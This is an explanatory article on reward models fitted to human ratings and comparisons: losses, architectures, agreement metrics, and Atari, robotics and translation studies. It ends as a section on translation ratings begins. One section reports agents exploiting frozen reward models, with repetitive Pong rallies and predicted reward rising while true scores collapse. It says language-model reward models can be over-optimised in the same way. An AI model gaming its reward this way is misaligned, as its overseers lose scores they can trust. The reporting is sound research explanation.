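# Reward models trained to stand in for human raters: training, architecture and agreement with human scores

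## How a network learns to predict human judgements

A reward model is a neural network that scores another system's outputs in place of human raters. It takes in one output, such as a chatbot's answer, a translated sentence or a short clip of video game play, usually with its prompt or context. It returns a number meant to predict how people would judge that output. Developers collect a limited set of human judgements, train the network to predict them, and then use it to score as many new outputs as they like.

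The scores are mostly used for reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system makes attempts, receives a score for each one, and changes so that high-scoring attempts become more frequent. The system being trained is called the policy, and it may be a game-playing agent or a language model. When the scores come from people, or from a reward model fitted to people's judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

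### Why raters need a stand-in

Reinforcement learning needs far more scores than people can supply. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games for 50 million timesteps per game. Contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds per pair. An Atari clip covered 25 timesteps, so 50 million timesteps make two million clips, or a million pairs. At four seconds a pair, a rater would need about 1,100 hours to judge them all. The contractors answered only 5,500 comparisons per game, around five hours' work, and a reward model supplied the scores for everything else. At US minimum wage, 5,000 labels cost roughly $36, and the computing cost about $25.

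Human ratings are also scarce in translation. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, had 16 university students rate 800 machine translations, while the translation system had learned from 5.9 million sentence pairs. Training the system directly on the 800 rated translations raised its BLEU score, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 27.0 to 27.5. A reward model can extend a few hundred judgements to outputs that nobody has rated. Fitting one to the ratings and using it to score new translations during training instead raised BLEU to 28.1. Some of the extra gain may have come from the 90,000 translations with automatic scores that the reward model also learned from.

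### Regression on ratings

Suppose people have rated outputs one at a time on a fixed scale. The network can then learn by ordinary regression. For each output *i* it returns a prediction r(i), and training minimises the mean squared error over n rated outputs:

L = (1/n) Σ (rating(i) − r(i))²

If a rater gives an output a score of 4 and the network predicts 3.2, the squared error is 0.64. Its slope with respect to the prediction is 2 × (3.2 − 4) = −1.6. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, moves against the slope, so the prediction rises towards 4. When the prediction reaches 4, the slope is zero and this rating no longer changes it.

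Raters use the same scale differently; some rarely give a 5. Kreutzer and colleagues therefore standardised each rater's scores, averaged them across raters and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1 before fitting the network.

A practical advantage of regression is that the predictions keep the meaning of the original scale. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at the chip company NVIDIA trained a regression model on helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, and its scores typically stayed within that range. A 4 still meant "perfectly helpful" and a 0 "not helpful", so a developer can, for example, discard every answer that scores below 3.

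The drawback is that a five-point scale is too coarse to capture some preferences. In the same data, when two answers to a prompt had identical helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

### Classifying comparisons

The alternative is to show people two outputs, A and B, and ask which is better. According to *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on RLHF, almost all developers of language models train on pairs and keep ratings as supplementary data. A comparison has two possible results, so the task becomes binary classification. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, describes the task this way.

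The network scores each output separately, and a formula turns the two scores into a probability. This matters later, because the policy will present single outputs for scoring, with no rival beside them. The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his online textbook, derives it in a few steps. Give each output a positive strength p, and let the chance that A wins be p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Write each strength as e raised to a score r, which may be any number, positive or negative. Then divide top and bottom by the strength of A:

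P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wide gap gives a probability close to 0 or 1. Chess uses the difference between two players' Elo ratings in the same way to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) also derives the Bradley-Terry formula from a psychological model of choice, in which a person perceives the worth of each output plus a random error and picks whichever seems better at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. In this model, people contradict themselves often when two outputs are close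 in worth and hardly ever when they are far apart.

The training loss is the cross-entropy, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the human's actual choice. For a pair in which the human chose A:

L = −log σ(r(A) − r(B))

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default objective for reward models trained on pairs. If raters may declare a tie, it usually counts as half a win for each side, and the loss is the average of the losses for each side winning.

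### A worked example

Suppose the network gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) = 0.69, so the network predicts a 69% chance that a human prefers A. If the human chose A, the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the human chose B, which had a predicted chance of 31%, the loss is −log 0.31 = 1.17.

Gradient descent moves each score against the slope of the loss. When A wins, the slope is −(1 − 0.69) = −0.31 for A's score and +0.31 for B's, so A's score rises and B's falls by the same amount. When B wins, the slopes are +0.69 and −0.69, so the scores move towards each other. The table shows one step of size 0.5, treating the scores as if they could be changed directly.

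| Human's choice | Loss | Slope for r(A) | Slope for r(B) | r(A), r(B) after the step | New P(A preferred to B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.37 | −0.31 | +0.31 | 1.355, 0.245 | 0.75 |
| B | 1.17 | +0.69 | −0.69 | 0.855, 0.745 | 0.53 |
| Tie | 0.77 | +0.19 | −0.19 | 1.105, 0.495 | 0.65 |

When a reward model scores one response 0.8 higher than another, a rater's choice of the lower-scored response moves the scores 2.2 times (e^0.8) as far as a choice of the higher-scored one. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a paper on removing biases from reward models, shows that swapping the winner and loser of a pair multiplies the gradient by −e^gap, where the gap is the original winner's score minus the loser's. At a gap of 5, the gradient becomes about 148 times as large.

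The loss concentrates on the pairs that the network gets wrong. The weight on a pair is 1 − σ(gap), where the gap is the winner's score minus the loser's. It is about one half when the scores are similar and approaches 1 when the network confidently ranks the pair the wrong way round. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this implicit hard-example mining, but is slightly off in placing the largest gradients at pairs with similar scores. Some of the confidently misranked pairs will be the rater's mistakes. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random. Under that assumption, no choice has a probability below 0.05, so the loss on a single comparison cannot exceed 3.0, however wide the gap.

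Training changes the scores indirectly. Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights, which also shifts the scores of outputs outside the pair. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) splits the size of the weight change into two factors, the prediction error just described and the distance between the network's internal representations of the two outputs. When those representations are almost alike, the gradients of the two scores nearly cancel and the weights barely move, even if the ranking is wrong. This can happen with a correct solution and a near-copy that has one faulty step, so the network may learn slowest from some of the distinctions that people care about most.

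### Scores have no natural zero

Adding 100 to both scores in the example gives A 101.2 and B 100.4, but the gap stays at 0.8 and the probability at 0.69. The loss doesn't change either, so no number of comparisons can show which set of scores is right. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that the constant may even differ from prompt to prompt, because each comparison is between answers to the same prompt. If an answer to one question scores 3 and an answer to another scores 2, the scores therefore don't show which answer is better.

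Doubling the scores to 2.4 and 0.8, however, widens the gap to 1.6 and raises the probability to 0.83. The formula therefore fixes the spread of the scores, but only by assuming how consistent people are. Lee and colleagues make this assumption explicit in their simulated raters by multiplying the scores by a rationality constant β before applying the logistic function. At β = 0 the rater chooses at random, and as β grows without limit the rater always picks the higher score. Comparisons determine only the product of β and the score, and the standard loss sets β to 1.

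Definite scores require a separate rule to fix the scale. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires all scores to sum to zero. Zeng and colleagues note that the scores become unique once the score of one reference output is known. Christiano and colleagues normalised the predicted rewards to zero mean and a constant standard deviation (0.05 for the Atari games and 1 for simulated robots) to keep their usual training settings.

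Without such a rule, the scores can fall in any range. Wang and colleagues' best Bradley-Terry model gave scores from −33.50 to 2.654 on a standard test set. A single score from such a model is not the probability that the output is good, and a fixed cut-off for quality makes no sense. Reinforcement learning can still use these scores. Two common algorithms, RLOO and GRPO, draw several answers to the same prompt and subtract an average of their scores, which removes any constant added to all of them. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which puts their spread on a standard scale.

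### Which set-up predicts better

Christiano and colleagues replaced the human with a program that knew the true reward, then trained one network on the program's comparisons and another on its scores. Comparisons worked much better on the simulated robots, probably because rewards there vary widely in size, which makes regression hard. Neither method was consistently better on the Atari games, where the rewards had been reduced to little more than their sign.

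Kreutzer and colleagues got the opposite result with real raters. Their regression model correlated more strongly with an independent measure of translation error than their Bradley-Terry model did (0.22 against 0.13 in absolute value), and it improved the translation system slightly more. The raters, who were students, had rated 800 translations singly but compared only 400 pairs, so the Bradley-Terry model had fewer labels to learn from. They found comparisons a little easier than single ratings (5.7 against 4.8 on a ten-point scale), but did not agree with one another noticeably more when making them.

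Wang and colleagues ran the best-matched test, with ratings and comparisons for the same prompts and answers and the same 70-billion-parameter language model. Regression on helpfulness alone scored 93.0 on RewardBench, a test set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The plain Bradley-Terry loss scored 91.5, and a version that multiplied each pair's loss by the strength of the preference (1 for "slightly better", 3 for "much better") scored 92.7. Starting that weighted version from the finished regression model gave 93.7. The 0.3-point difference between regression and the weighted loss alone is too small to rank them, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the loss uses everything the annotators recorded. Developers can therefore choose regression when they need scores with a fixed meaning, and comparisons when ratings are unreliable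 or too coarse.

### Two senses of "differentiable"

A function is differentiable if it has a slope, so we can compute how a small change in the input changes the result. A reward model can be differentiable with respect to its weights or to the output it scores.

The loss is a differentiable function of every weight in the network, and an algorithm called backpropagation computes its slope with respect to each weight in one backward pass. The rater's verdict enters the loss as a fixed label, so these slopes can be computed from the network and the loss formula without differentiating the rater's judgement.

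One can also hold the weights fixed and calculate how the score would change with a slight change in the output, such as making one pixel brighter or one audio sample louder. This slope can usually be calculated for images and sound. Text can't change from one word to another in small steps, so the slope exists only for the vectors that represent the words inside the network.

Ordinary reinforcement learning does not use this second kind of slope. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms that Zeng and colleagues describe, the policy produces an output y for a prompt x with probability π(y|x), and the update follows

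r(x, y) × ∇ log π(y|x)

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's weights. The score r is only a multiplier, so the algorithm would run unchanged if r came from a game's scoreboard or a person typing numbers. Some developers of speech and image generators, however, send the reward model's gradient back into the generator, so they need a score that is differentiable with respect to the generator's output.

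### The networks

Neither loss requires a particular kind of network. A reward model needs an encoder, which turns text, images or sound into a vector, and a scalar head, which is a final layer that turns the vector into one number. Researchers have used three families of network as encoders.

A convolutional network slides small filters across its input and applies the same weights at every position, so a filter that responds to a certain edge or shape will respond to it anywhere in a picture. Later layers combine these local responses into larger patterns. Christiano and colleagues used a small convolutional network to score Atari frames. The same idea works on text, where a filter spans a few neighbouring words.

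A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory vector from each step to the next. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds gates that control what the memory keeps, which helps with long sentences. Two LSTMs can run over the same sentence in opposite directions, so every word has context from both sides. Kreutzer and colleagues put a convolutional layer on top of such a pair.

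A transformer processes all the tokens in a text (words or pieces of words) in parallel. In each layer, it computes weights for each token over the other tokens and takes a weighted average of their vectors, which is called self-attention. Most large language models let a token draw only on earlier ones, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text. Lambert writes that a reward model built on a language model usually passes this vector through a linear layer to produce the score. Reward models range from a few hundred million to 70 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues estimate that scoring an answer takes about as much computation as generating one token.

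### Measures of agreement

Researchers test a reward model on held-out data, that is, on human judgements kept out of training. Four measures recur.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the model gives the human-preferred output the higher score. Random guessing yields 50%. The measure ignores the size of the gap between scores, so a model that gives the right answer a 51% probability of being preferred is rated the same as one that gives it 99%. Accuracy also depends heavily on which pairs are in the test. Wang and colleagues' regression model scored 97.2% on RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs and 84.2% on a category that compares good answers with great ones.

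When people have given ratings, Pearson correlation measures how closely a plot of the model's scores against those ratings follows a straight line. It ranges from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). Adding a constant to all the scores or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change it, so it suits models whose scores have an arbitrary scale. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so only the order counts. For example, suppose people rated five outputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the model scored them 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 5. Spearman correlation is 1 because the model put the outputs in the same order as people did, but Pearson correlation is only 0.74 because the jump from 0.3 to 5 takes the points off a straight line.

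Krippendorff's alpha mostly measures how well raters agree with each other. It is 1 minus the ratio of the disagreement observed on the same items to the disagreement expected by chance. On a numerical scale, disagreement is the average squared difference between two ratings. If that average is 1.5 for ratings of the same item and 2.0 for randomly paired ratings, alpha is 1 − 1.5/2.0 = 0.25. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Alpha can be used with any number of raters and when some ratings are missing.

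Human raters sometimes agree only weakly with each other. In a study by Kreutzer and colleagues, agreement among student raters was 0.23 on five-point ratings and 0.24 on comparisons. Standardising each student's ratings raised the first figure to 0.28. This much disagreement limits how closely any reward model can match an individual rater.

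## Small networks trained on clip comparisons in games and robotics

Christiano and colleagues' largest reward model scored clips of Atari games and had about 65,000 parameters, roughly a millionth as many as Wang and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model. A smaller network scored simulated robots.

Three processes ran at the same time. The agent played and adjusted its policy to collect more predicted reward. Software picked pairs of clips from its play and sent them to a contractor. The reward model trained on the contractor's answers and supplied updated rewards to the agent. In the Atari runs, the first 500 comparisons showed an untrained agent. Later comparisons showed the agent as it improved, and were collected less often as training went on. The reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 answers so that the agent's newest behaviour had enough weight.

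### From one choice to a reward for every timestep

A contractor makes one choice per pair of clips, but the agent needs a reward at every timestep. Christiano and colleagues therefore added up the predicted rewards within each clip and put the two sums into the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ r(A, t) − Σ r(B, t))

Here r(A, t) is the predicted reward at timestep t of clip A. If the predicted reward at each of the 25 timesteps in an Atari clip A is 0.04 higher than at the matching timestep of clip B, A's total is 1.0 higher, and the predicted chance that a human prefers A is 73%.

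The formula contains only the sums, so a choice of A pushes all 25 of A's rewards up equally. If A shows a second of empty space and then an exploding enemy ship, the label raises the reward for both. Over many comparisons, though, explosions appear mostly in preferred clips, while empty space appears in preferred and rejected clips alike. The increases and decreases for empty space therefore largely cancel, while the reward for explosions stays higher.

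The instructions to contractors fit this calculation. Contractors had to choose the clip in which better things happened and ignore how each agent had reached its situation, even if one had more lives left. They also played each Atari game for five minutes before judging clips from it.

To avoid revealing the reward, Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score on the Atari screen and hid the signals that mark a lost life or the end of a game. For the robots, they dropped the penalty on large motor forces from the true reward, because a person watching a video can't see force.

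### The two networks

The robot network takes as input the numbers that describe the robot's state and action. It has two hidden layers of 64 units each and one output. There are 4,096 weights between the hidden layers, and the total depends on how many numbers the input contains.

The Atari network takes four successive frames of 84×84 pixels, stacked into one input. Four frames show which way a ball is moving, which a single frame cannot. The stack passes through four convolutional layers with 16 filters each, then a layer of 64 units, then a single output. In the table, the stride is the number of pixels a filter moves between positions.

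| Layer | Size of output | Weights and biases |
|---|---|---|
| 7×7 filters, stride 3 | 26×26×16 | 3,152 |
| 5×5 filters, stride 2 | 11×11×16 | 6,416 |
| 3×3 filters, stride 1 | 9×9×16 | 2,320 |
| 3×3 filters, stride 1 | 7×7×16 | 2,320 |
| Fully connected layer | 64 | 50,240 |
| Output | 1 | 65 |
| Total | | 64,513 |

These counts are calculated from the published layer sizes, leaving out the few weights used for normalisation and assuming the filters stop at the edge of the picture. If the network padded the edges with zeros, the last convolutional output would measure 14×14 and the total would be about 215,000. Either way, more than three-quarters of the weights belong to the fully connected layer, which combines the filters' outputs from different parts of the screen.

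*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up by an overlapping team, reused this network on nine games and tried several ways to improve it. Adding the agent's action as an input did not help. Initializing the network with layers from one trained to classify small photographs slightly reduced the number of labels needed in a few games. Sharing weights between the reward model and the policy made training unstable.

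### Safeguards against overfitting

A network with 65,000 weights can memorise a few thousand choices, including the mistaken ones. Christiano and colleagues therefore used an ensemble of three networks for each task. They trained each network on a separate sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appeared several times and others not at all. They normalised the three outputs separately, then averaged them to get the agent's reward. Averaging reduces errors that only one network makes.

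The ensemble also helped choose which clips to show people. The software drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and kept those on which the three networks' predictions varied most. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, write this variance as p(1 − p), where p is the share of networks that favour the first clip. With three networks, the variance is zero when all agree and 0.22 when one differs from the other two.

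The evidence for choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement is mixed. Christiano and colleagues found that it led to worse performance on some tasks than choosing pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues dropped the ensemble because its uncertainty estimates brought no improvement over random choice and slowed training. Shin and colleagues, who drew their pairs from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour, found that ensemble disagreement worked better than the alternatives they tried, including running a single network several times with random units switched off.

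Christiano and colleagues also held back a fraction 1/e of the comparisons, about 37%, as a validation set for each network. A network that has memorised its training data does much worse on comparisons it has not seen. To limit this, they used L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared size of the weights that discourages the network from fitting accidental details. They kept the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss by raising the penalty when the ratio was above that range and lowering it when the ratio was below.

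The Atari reward model used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in its convolutional layers at each training step. This prevents the network from relying on any single unit to recognise a memorised clip.

Contractors could also declare a tie or click "can't tell". The training data excluded pairs marked "can't tell". A tie became a soft label, with half the weight on each clip. The loss on a tie is lowest, at log 2 (about 0.69), when the two clips' predicted rewards add up to the same total, so training on ties pulls the scores of equally good clips together. Lee and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with several simulated raters, and a rater that declared ties between similar clips produced better walkers than one that always picked the clip with the higher true reward.

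### The assumed 10% of random answers

The assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time caps the loss on any one comparison, and it also changes how strongly each answer affects the network. Ibarz and colleagues write the adjusted probability as

P′ = 0.9P + 0.05

where P is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability of a choice. The 0.05 is there because a random answer picks either clip half the time. The loss becomes −log P′, and its slope with respect to the gap between the two sums has size 0.9P(1 − P)/P′, where the plain loss has 1 − P. The table shows the effect (arithmetic).

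| P for the human's choice | Plain loss | Plain slope | Loss with P′ | Slope with P′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.80 | 1.47 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 1.97 | 0.58 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 | 2.83 | 0.15 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 1.00 | 2.98 | 0.02 |

Under the plain loss, the most surprising answers have the strongest influence on the weights. With P′, an answer's influence peaks when the network gave the human's choice a probability of about 0.19. The influence fades almost to nothing as that probability approaches zero, because such an answer is more likely to be a misclick. The drawback is that a correct answer also has little effect when the network is confidently wrong.

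Assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time amounts to assuming a 5% error rate, since half of the random answers would be right by luck. Ibarz and colleagues found that 5 to 10% of their contractors' labels were wrong. When they simulated errors at those rates, performance fell little in most games but sharply in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare. Lee and colleagues trained without adjusting the loss for random answers, using a simulated rater who was wrong 10% of the time, and their agents often did poorly. Their tasks and learning algorithms were different, so this is weak evidence that the adjustment helps.

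### Results with human labels

On the eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 labels came close to matching agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues also compared the human labels with those of a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. Depending on the task, a human label was between half as useful as one of the program's and equally useful, except on Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, where human labels did clearly better. The contractors had been told to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which turned out to be a useful intermediate goal.

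Agents whose reward model was trained on 1,400 simulated labels did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model gave credit to behaviour that usually leads to reward, such as getting into a good position, so the agent received useful feedback earlier.

The Atari results, with 5,500 human labels per game, were more mixed. On most of the seven games, training on human labels worked about as well as training on the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often matched training on 40% fewer simulated labels. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, training on human labels worked better than training on the true reward. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes a car and so rarely scores, but the contractors rewarded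 any progress towards overtaking.

These comparisons are rough because each human result comes from a single run and one of the researchers supplied the labels for two of the robot tasks.

The method also worked for goals with no ready-made score. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect. An Enduro agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to drive level with other cars for much of the time. The researchers made these comparisons themselves.

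### Clip length

Christiano and colleagues removed or changed one part of the method at a time, using simulated labels. With single-frame clips, which they tried only on the robots, the method needed many more comparisons to reach the same result. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. Human raters spent most of their time on very short clips working out what was happening, while for longer clips the judging time grew in proportion to length. The researchers chose the shortest length at which judging time was still proportional, since shorter clips would have saved little time.

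### Learned rewards and game scores

Neither Christiano and colleagues nor Ibarz and colleagues report pairwise accuracy on held-out human choices. The validation comparisons were used to tune the regularisation. Both teams judged the reward model mainly by the true score of the agent trained on it.

An agent's game score depends on its learning algorithm as well as on the reward model, so a low score is poor evidence of a bad reward model. Ibarz and colleagues compared their agent, trained on 6,800 simulated labels, with Christiano and colleagues' agent, trained on 5,500. The reward networks had the same layers, but Ibarz's agent scored 1,600 on Enduro and 3,000 on the shooting game Beamrider, while Christiano's scored 0 and 10,000.

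In their main experiments, Ibarz and colleagues had agents first imitate recordings of an expert player and then learn from up to 6,800 comparisons per game, about nine hours of labelling at their estimate of 750 labels an hour. They also checked the learned reward directly by plotting it against the game's own reward, with both summed over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. The zero point and scale of a learned reward are arbitrary, so any rising straight line is a perfect match.

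With simulated labels, the match was reasonably good in most games and better over the longer stretches. With labels from contractors, it varied.

| Game | Match between the game's reward and the reward learned from contractors |
|---|---|
| Enduro | Good, especially over 1,000 steps |
| Q*bert and Hero | Misses small differences over 25 steps, such as one tile or two in Q*bert; good over 1,000 steps |
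| Montezuma's Revenge | Poor; the contractors punished deaths, which cost no points, and the game is very sensitive to wrong labels |
| Pong and Breakout | Poor; the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring |

The poor matches led to odd play. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent became passive, since doing nothing avoids death. In Pong and Breakout, letting the ball drop was sometimes worthwhile because the restart offered an easy hit. However, a model can match the game's reward poorly and still predict the contractors' choices well. If they preferred a player who stays alive, a network that penalises death has learned their preference correctly. Only a test on held-out human choices could show whether the model predicted the contractors badly or learned a preference that differs from the game's reward.

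Another limit is that the labels record which clip is better but not by how much. A clip worth 10 points gets the same label when compared with one worth 11 as with one worth 100. The network can learn that the second difference is larger only from further comparisons with clips of intermediate value. In the submarine game Seaquest, the reward model failed to capture how much more the player earns for surfacing with a full load of divers than for shooting enemies.

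Training loss can also mislead. The lowest loss a reward model can reach depends on the number of ties, because each tie has a loss of at least 0.69. In Enduro, the loss was more than four times this minimum, the worst of the nine games, yet the learned reward closely followed the game score and the agent played well. Enduro awards points continuously according to speed, so two nearly identical clips often differ by a single point, and the simulated rater still picked one as better. The network could not predict these choices, but it learned that crashes are bad, which was enough for good driving. For the same reason, a reward model could have low pairwise accuracy on a test with many near-ties and still provide a good training signal.

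### Exploiting a reward model that has stopped learning

A reward model learns from the behaviour in its clips, but the agent's behaviour changes during training. Christiano and colleagues tested reward models trained only on labels collected at the start. In Pong, the reward model sometimes captured only part of the true reward, so the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win any. This led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

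In a harsher test, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from their most successful run on each game and trained a new agent from scratch on its scores. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than the agent whose reward model kept learning, even though fixed scores should be easier to learn from. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose steeply while the true score collapsed. Reward models for language models can be over-optimised in the same way.

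The frozen models had been good enough to train successful agents the first time, but the new agent took a different path through the game and reached situations that the reward model scored too highly. The weakness was partly one of timing. Several models matched the game's reward over long stretches but not from moment to moment, and agents can exploit a reward that arrives slightly too early or too late.

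When people keep labelling clips during training, they see an exploit as soon as the agent uses it often, and can mark it as bad. Ibarz and colleagues saw only temporary drops in the true score with this method, mostly when the labels contained many errors. It works only if someone keeps judging new clips for as long as the agent trains, and if the exploit looks bad in a clip of less than two seconds.

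### When the reward depends on history

The Atari network scores each moment from four frames. A reward that depends only on the current state and action is called Markovian, and a small network without memory can represent it. But such a network gives the same reward to any two moments with identical inputs, even when earlier events should make their rewards differ.

*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) presents five tasks in which the reward depends on earlier events. In the Key task, an agent moves around a square and earns 1 point for each timestep in a treasure zone, but only if it has already visited another zone to collect a key. The network receives only the agent's position, so its input in the treasure zone is the same whether or not the agent has the key. A network without memory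 must therefore predict the same reward in both cases. If the agent has the key in half of them, the best prediction is 0.5, but the correct reward is always 0 or 1. Adding whether the agent holds the key to the input would solve this, so memory is needed only when the current observation omits information that affects the reward.

The missing information may also lie in the person who judges. Psychologists have found that people rate an experience largely by its most intense moment and its end, a pattern known as the peak-end rule. A rater who has just seen a robot fall may judge the next second of walking differently. Early and colleagues cover both cases with a hidden state h, which is updated at each timestep from the previous hidden state, the observation s and the action a:

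h(t+1) = δ(h(t), s(t), a(t)), reward(t) = R(s(t), a(t), h(t+1))

An LSTM already has this structure, with its memory vector as the hidden state. Early and colleagues used an LSTM with a memory of two numbers, which was enough for each of the five tasks. In their best version, the final layers receive both the memory and the current observation, so the memory only has to store the past. The network predicts a reward at each timestep, and training minimizes the squared error between the sum of these predictions and the episode's true total reward.

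On the Key task, the network without memory had a mean squared error of 7.76 on the total reward of unseen episodes, and the best LSTM version had 0.39. Another version, which computed the total directly from the final memory, had a slightly lower error of 0.36, but its rewards for individual timesteps, which an agent learns from, were about ten times less accurate.

The agent also needs the memory, because even with the correct reward, an agent that sees only its position can't tell whether to head for the key or the treasure. Early and colleagues therefore gave the agent the LSTM's memory along with the observation. In an adapted moon-landing game, where the craft must stay on the pad for 50 timesteps and then take off and hover, only agents that used the best version reliably learned to hover.

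All of these labels came from a program that knew the exact total for each episode. People give noisier and much less detailed judgements. Early and colleagues imitated the noise by swapping labels between episodes. In nearly every case, they had to swap at least 30% of the labels before the best LSTM was as inaccurate as the memoryless network trained on perfect labels. They did not test comparisons or human raters.

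### A transformer for clip comparisons

In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) tested a reward model with memory on human comparisons. They questioned two assumptions behind the usual sum of rewards: that each moment can be scored without its history, and that all moments count equally. Lee and colleagues had already relaxed the second assumption with a simulated rater that gives the most weight to the end of a clip. It multiplies each reward by 0.9 for every timestep that follows, so a moment ten steps before the end counts about a third as much as the last one.

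Kim and colleagues let the network learn the weights from the human choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ w(A, t) r(A, t) − Σ w(B, t) r(B, t))

A small one-layer transformer processes the clip of 100 timesteps. Each timestep can draw only on itself and earlier ones, so the reward r(A, t) depends on everything up to time t. A second attention layer uses the whole clip to compute the weights w(A, t), which add up to 1. In a maze task with a four-legged robot, the weights rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped onto its back. After training, the agent uses only the rewards.

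Kim and colleagues compared this model with a two-layer network without memory and with Early and colleagues' LSTM. They made between 100 and 1,000 choices per dataset themselves and trained all three models on them. They then used each model's learned rewards to train agents on recorded behaviour, and repeated the test with choices made by a program that picked the clip with the higher true reward. The table shows average scores. For the maze and walking tasks, 0 is the score of a random agent and 100 that of an expert. For the robot arm, scores are success rates in per cent.

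| Task | Labels | True reward | No memory | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Human | 59 | 20 | 24 | 49 |
| Maze | Program | 59 | 26 | 39 | 50 |
| Walking and hopping | Human | 84 | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| Walking and hopping | Program | 84 | 80 | 86 | 80 |
| Robot arm | Human | 79 | 73 | 69 | 75 |
| Robot arm | Program | 79 | 77 | 73 | 78 |

With human labels, the transformer had the highest average in all three groups and scored highest on 9 of the 12 datasets, although some of those leads were well within the variation between runs. With the program's labels, its lead remained in the maze but disappeared in the walking tasks. This fits the idea that people take context into account. The program's labels often differed from the human ones. In one maze pair, the program chose the robot nearer the goal even though it had flipped over, while the human chose the one still on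 its feet. Testing only with simulated raters could therefore miss the advantage of a reward model with memory.

The comparison does not show that attention is better than recurrence, because the transformer learned how to weight its rewards while the LSTM weighted them equally. That difference may explain part of the gain, and Kim and colleagues did not test an LSTM with learned weights. They also measured success by the agents' scores and by their own preferences between agents, so the results are weak evidence of how well the model would predict an outsider's choices.

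Agents' scores on recorded data need extra caution because an agent can learn good behaviour from the recordings without a useful reward, if they contain enough of it. Shin and colleagues replaced the true rewards in many such benchmarks with zeros or a constant, and the agents often did as well as before or better. One of Kim and colleagues' walking datasets seems to be such a case, since agents scored between 108 and 110 with the true reward and with all three reward models. In the maze, the average score ranged from 20 to 59 depending on the reward, so those results are better evidence for the transformer.

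Kim and colleagues also trained a one-legged robot to do double backflips, this time with new practice in the simulator. A rater must count the turns since take-off to tell a double flip from a single one, and the robot's position at any instant does not show that count. The transformer learned the task from 300 comparisons, but an agent trained with the memoryless reward model failed.

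## Convolutional, recurrent and BERT encoders for translations and summaries

Two teams trained reward models on human judgements of text shortly before large language models became the usual choice for this work. Kreutzer and colleagues used judgements of 800 translations, and Böhm, Gao and colleagues used ratings of 2,500 summaries of news articles in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019). A network can't learn what words mean from so few texts, so both teams started from word or sentence vectors that other networks had learned from large collections of text. Kreutzer's reward model did better when trained on ratings, while Böhm's did better when trained on comparisons.

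### How consistently people judge translations

An earlier translation project tried to learn from 148,000 star ratings that users of a shopping site gave to translated product titles. It failed, and the researchers suspected the ratings were unreliable. Kreutzer and colleagues therefore measured reliability before training anything.

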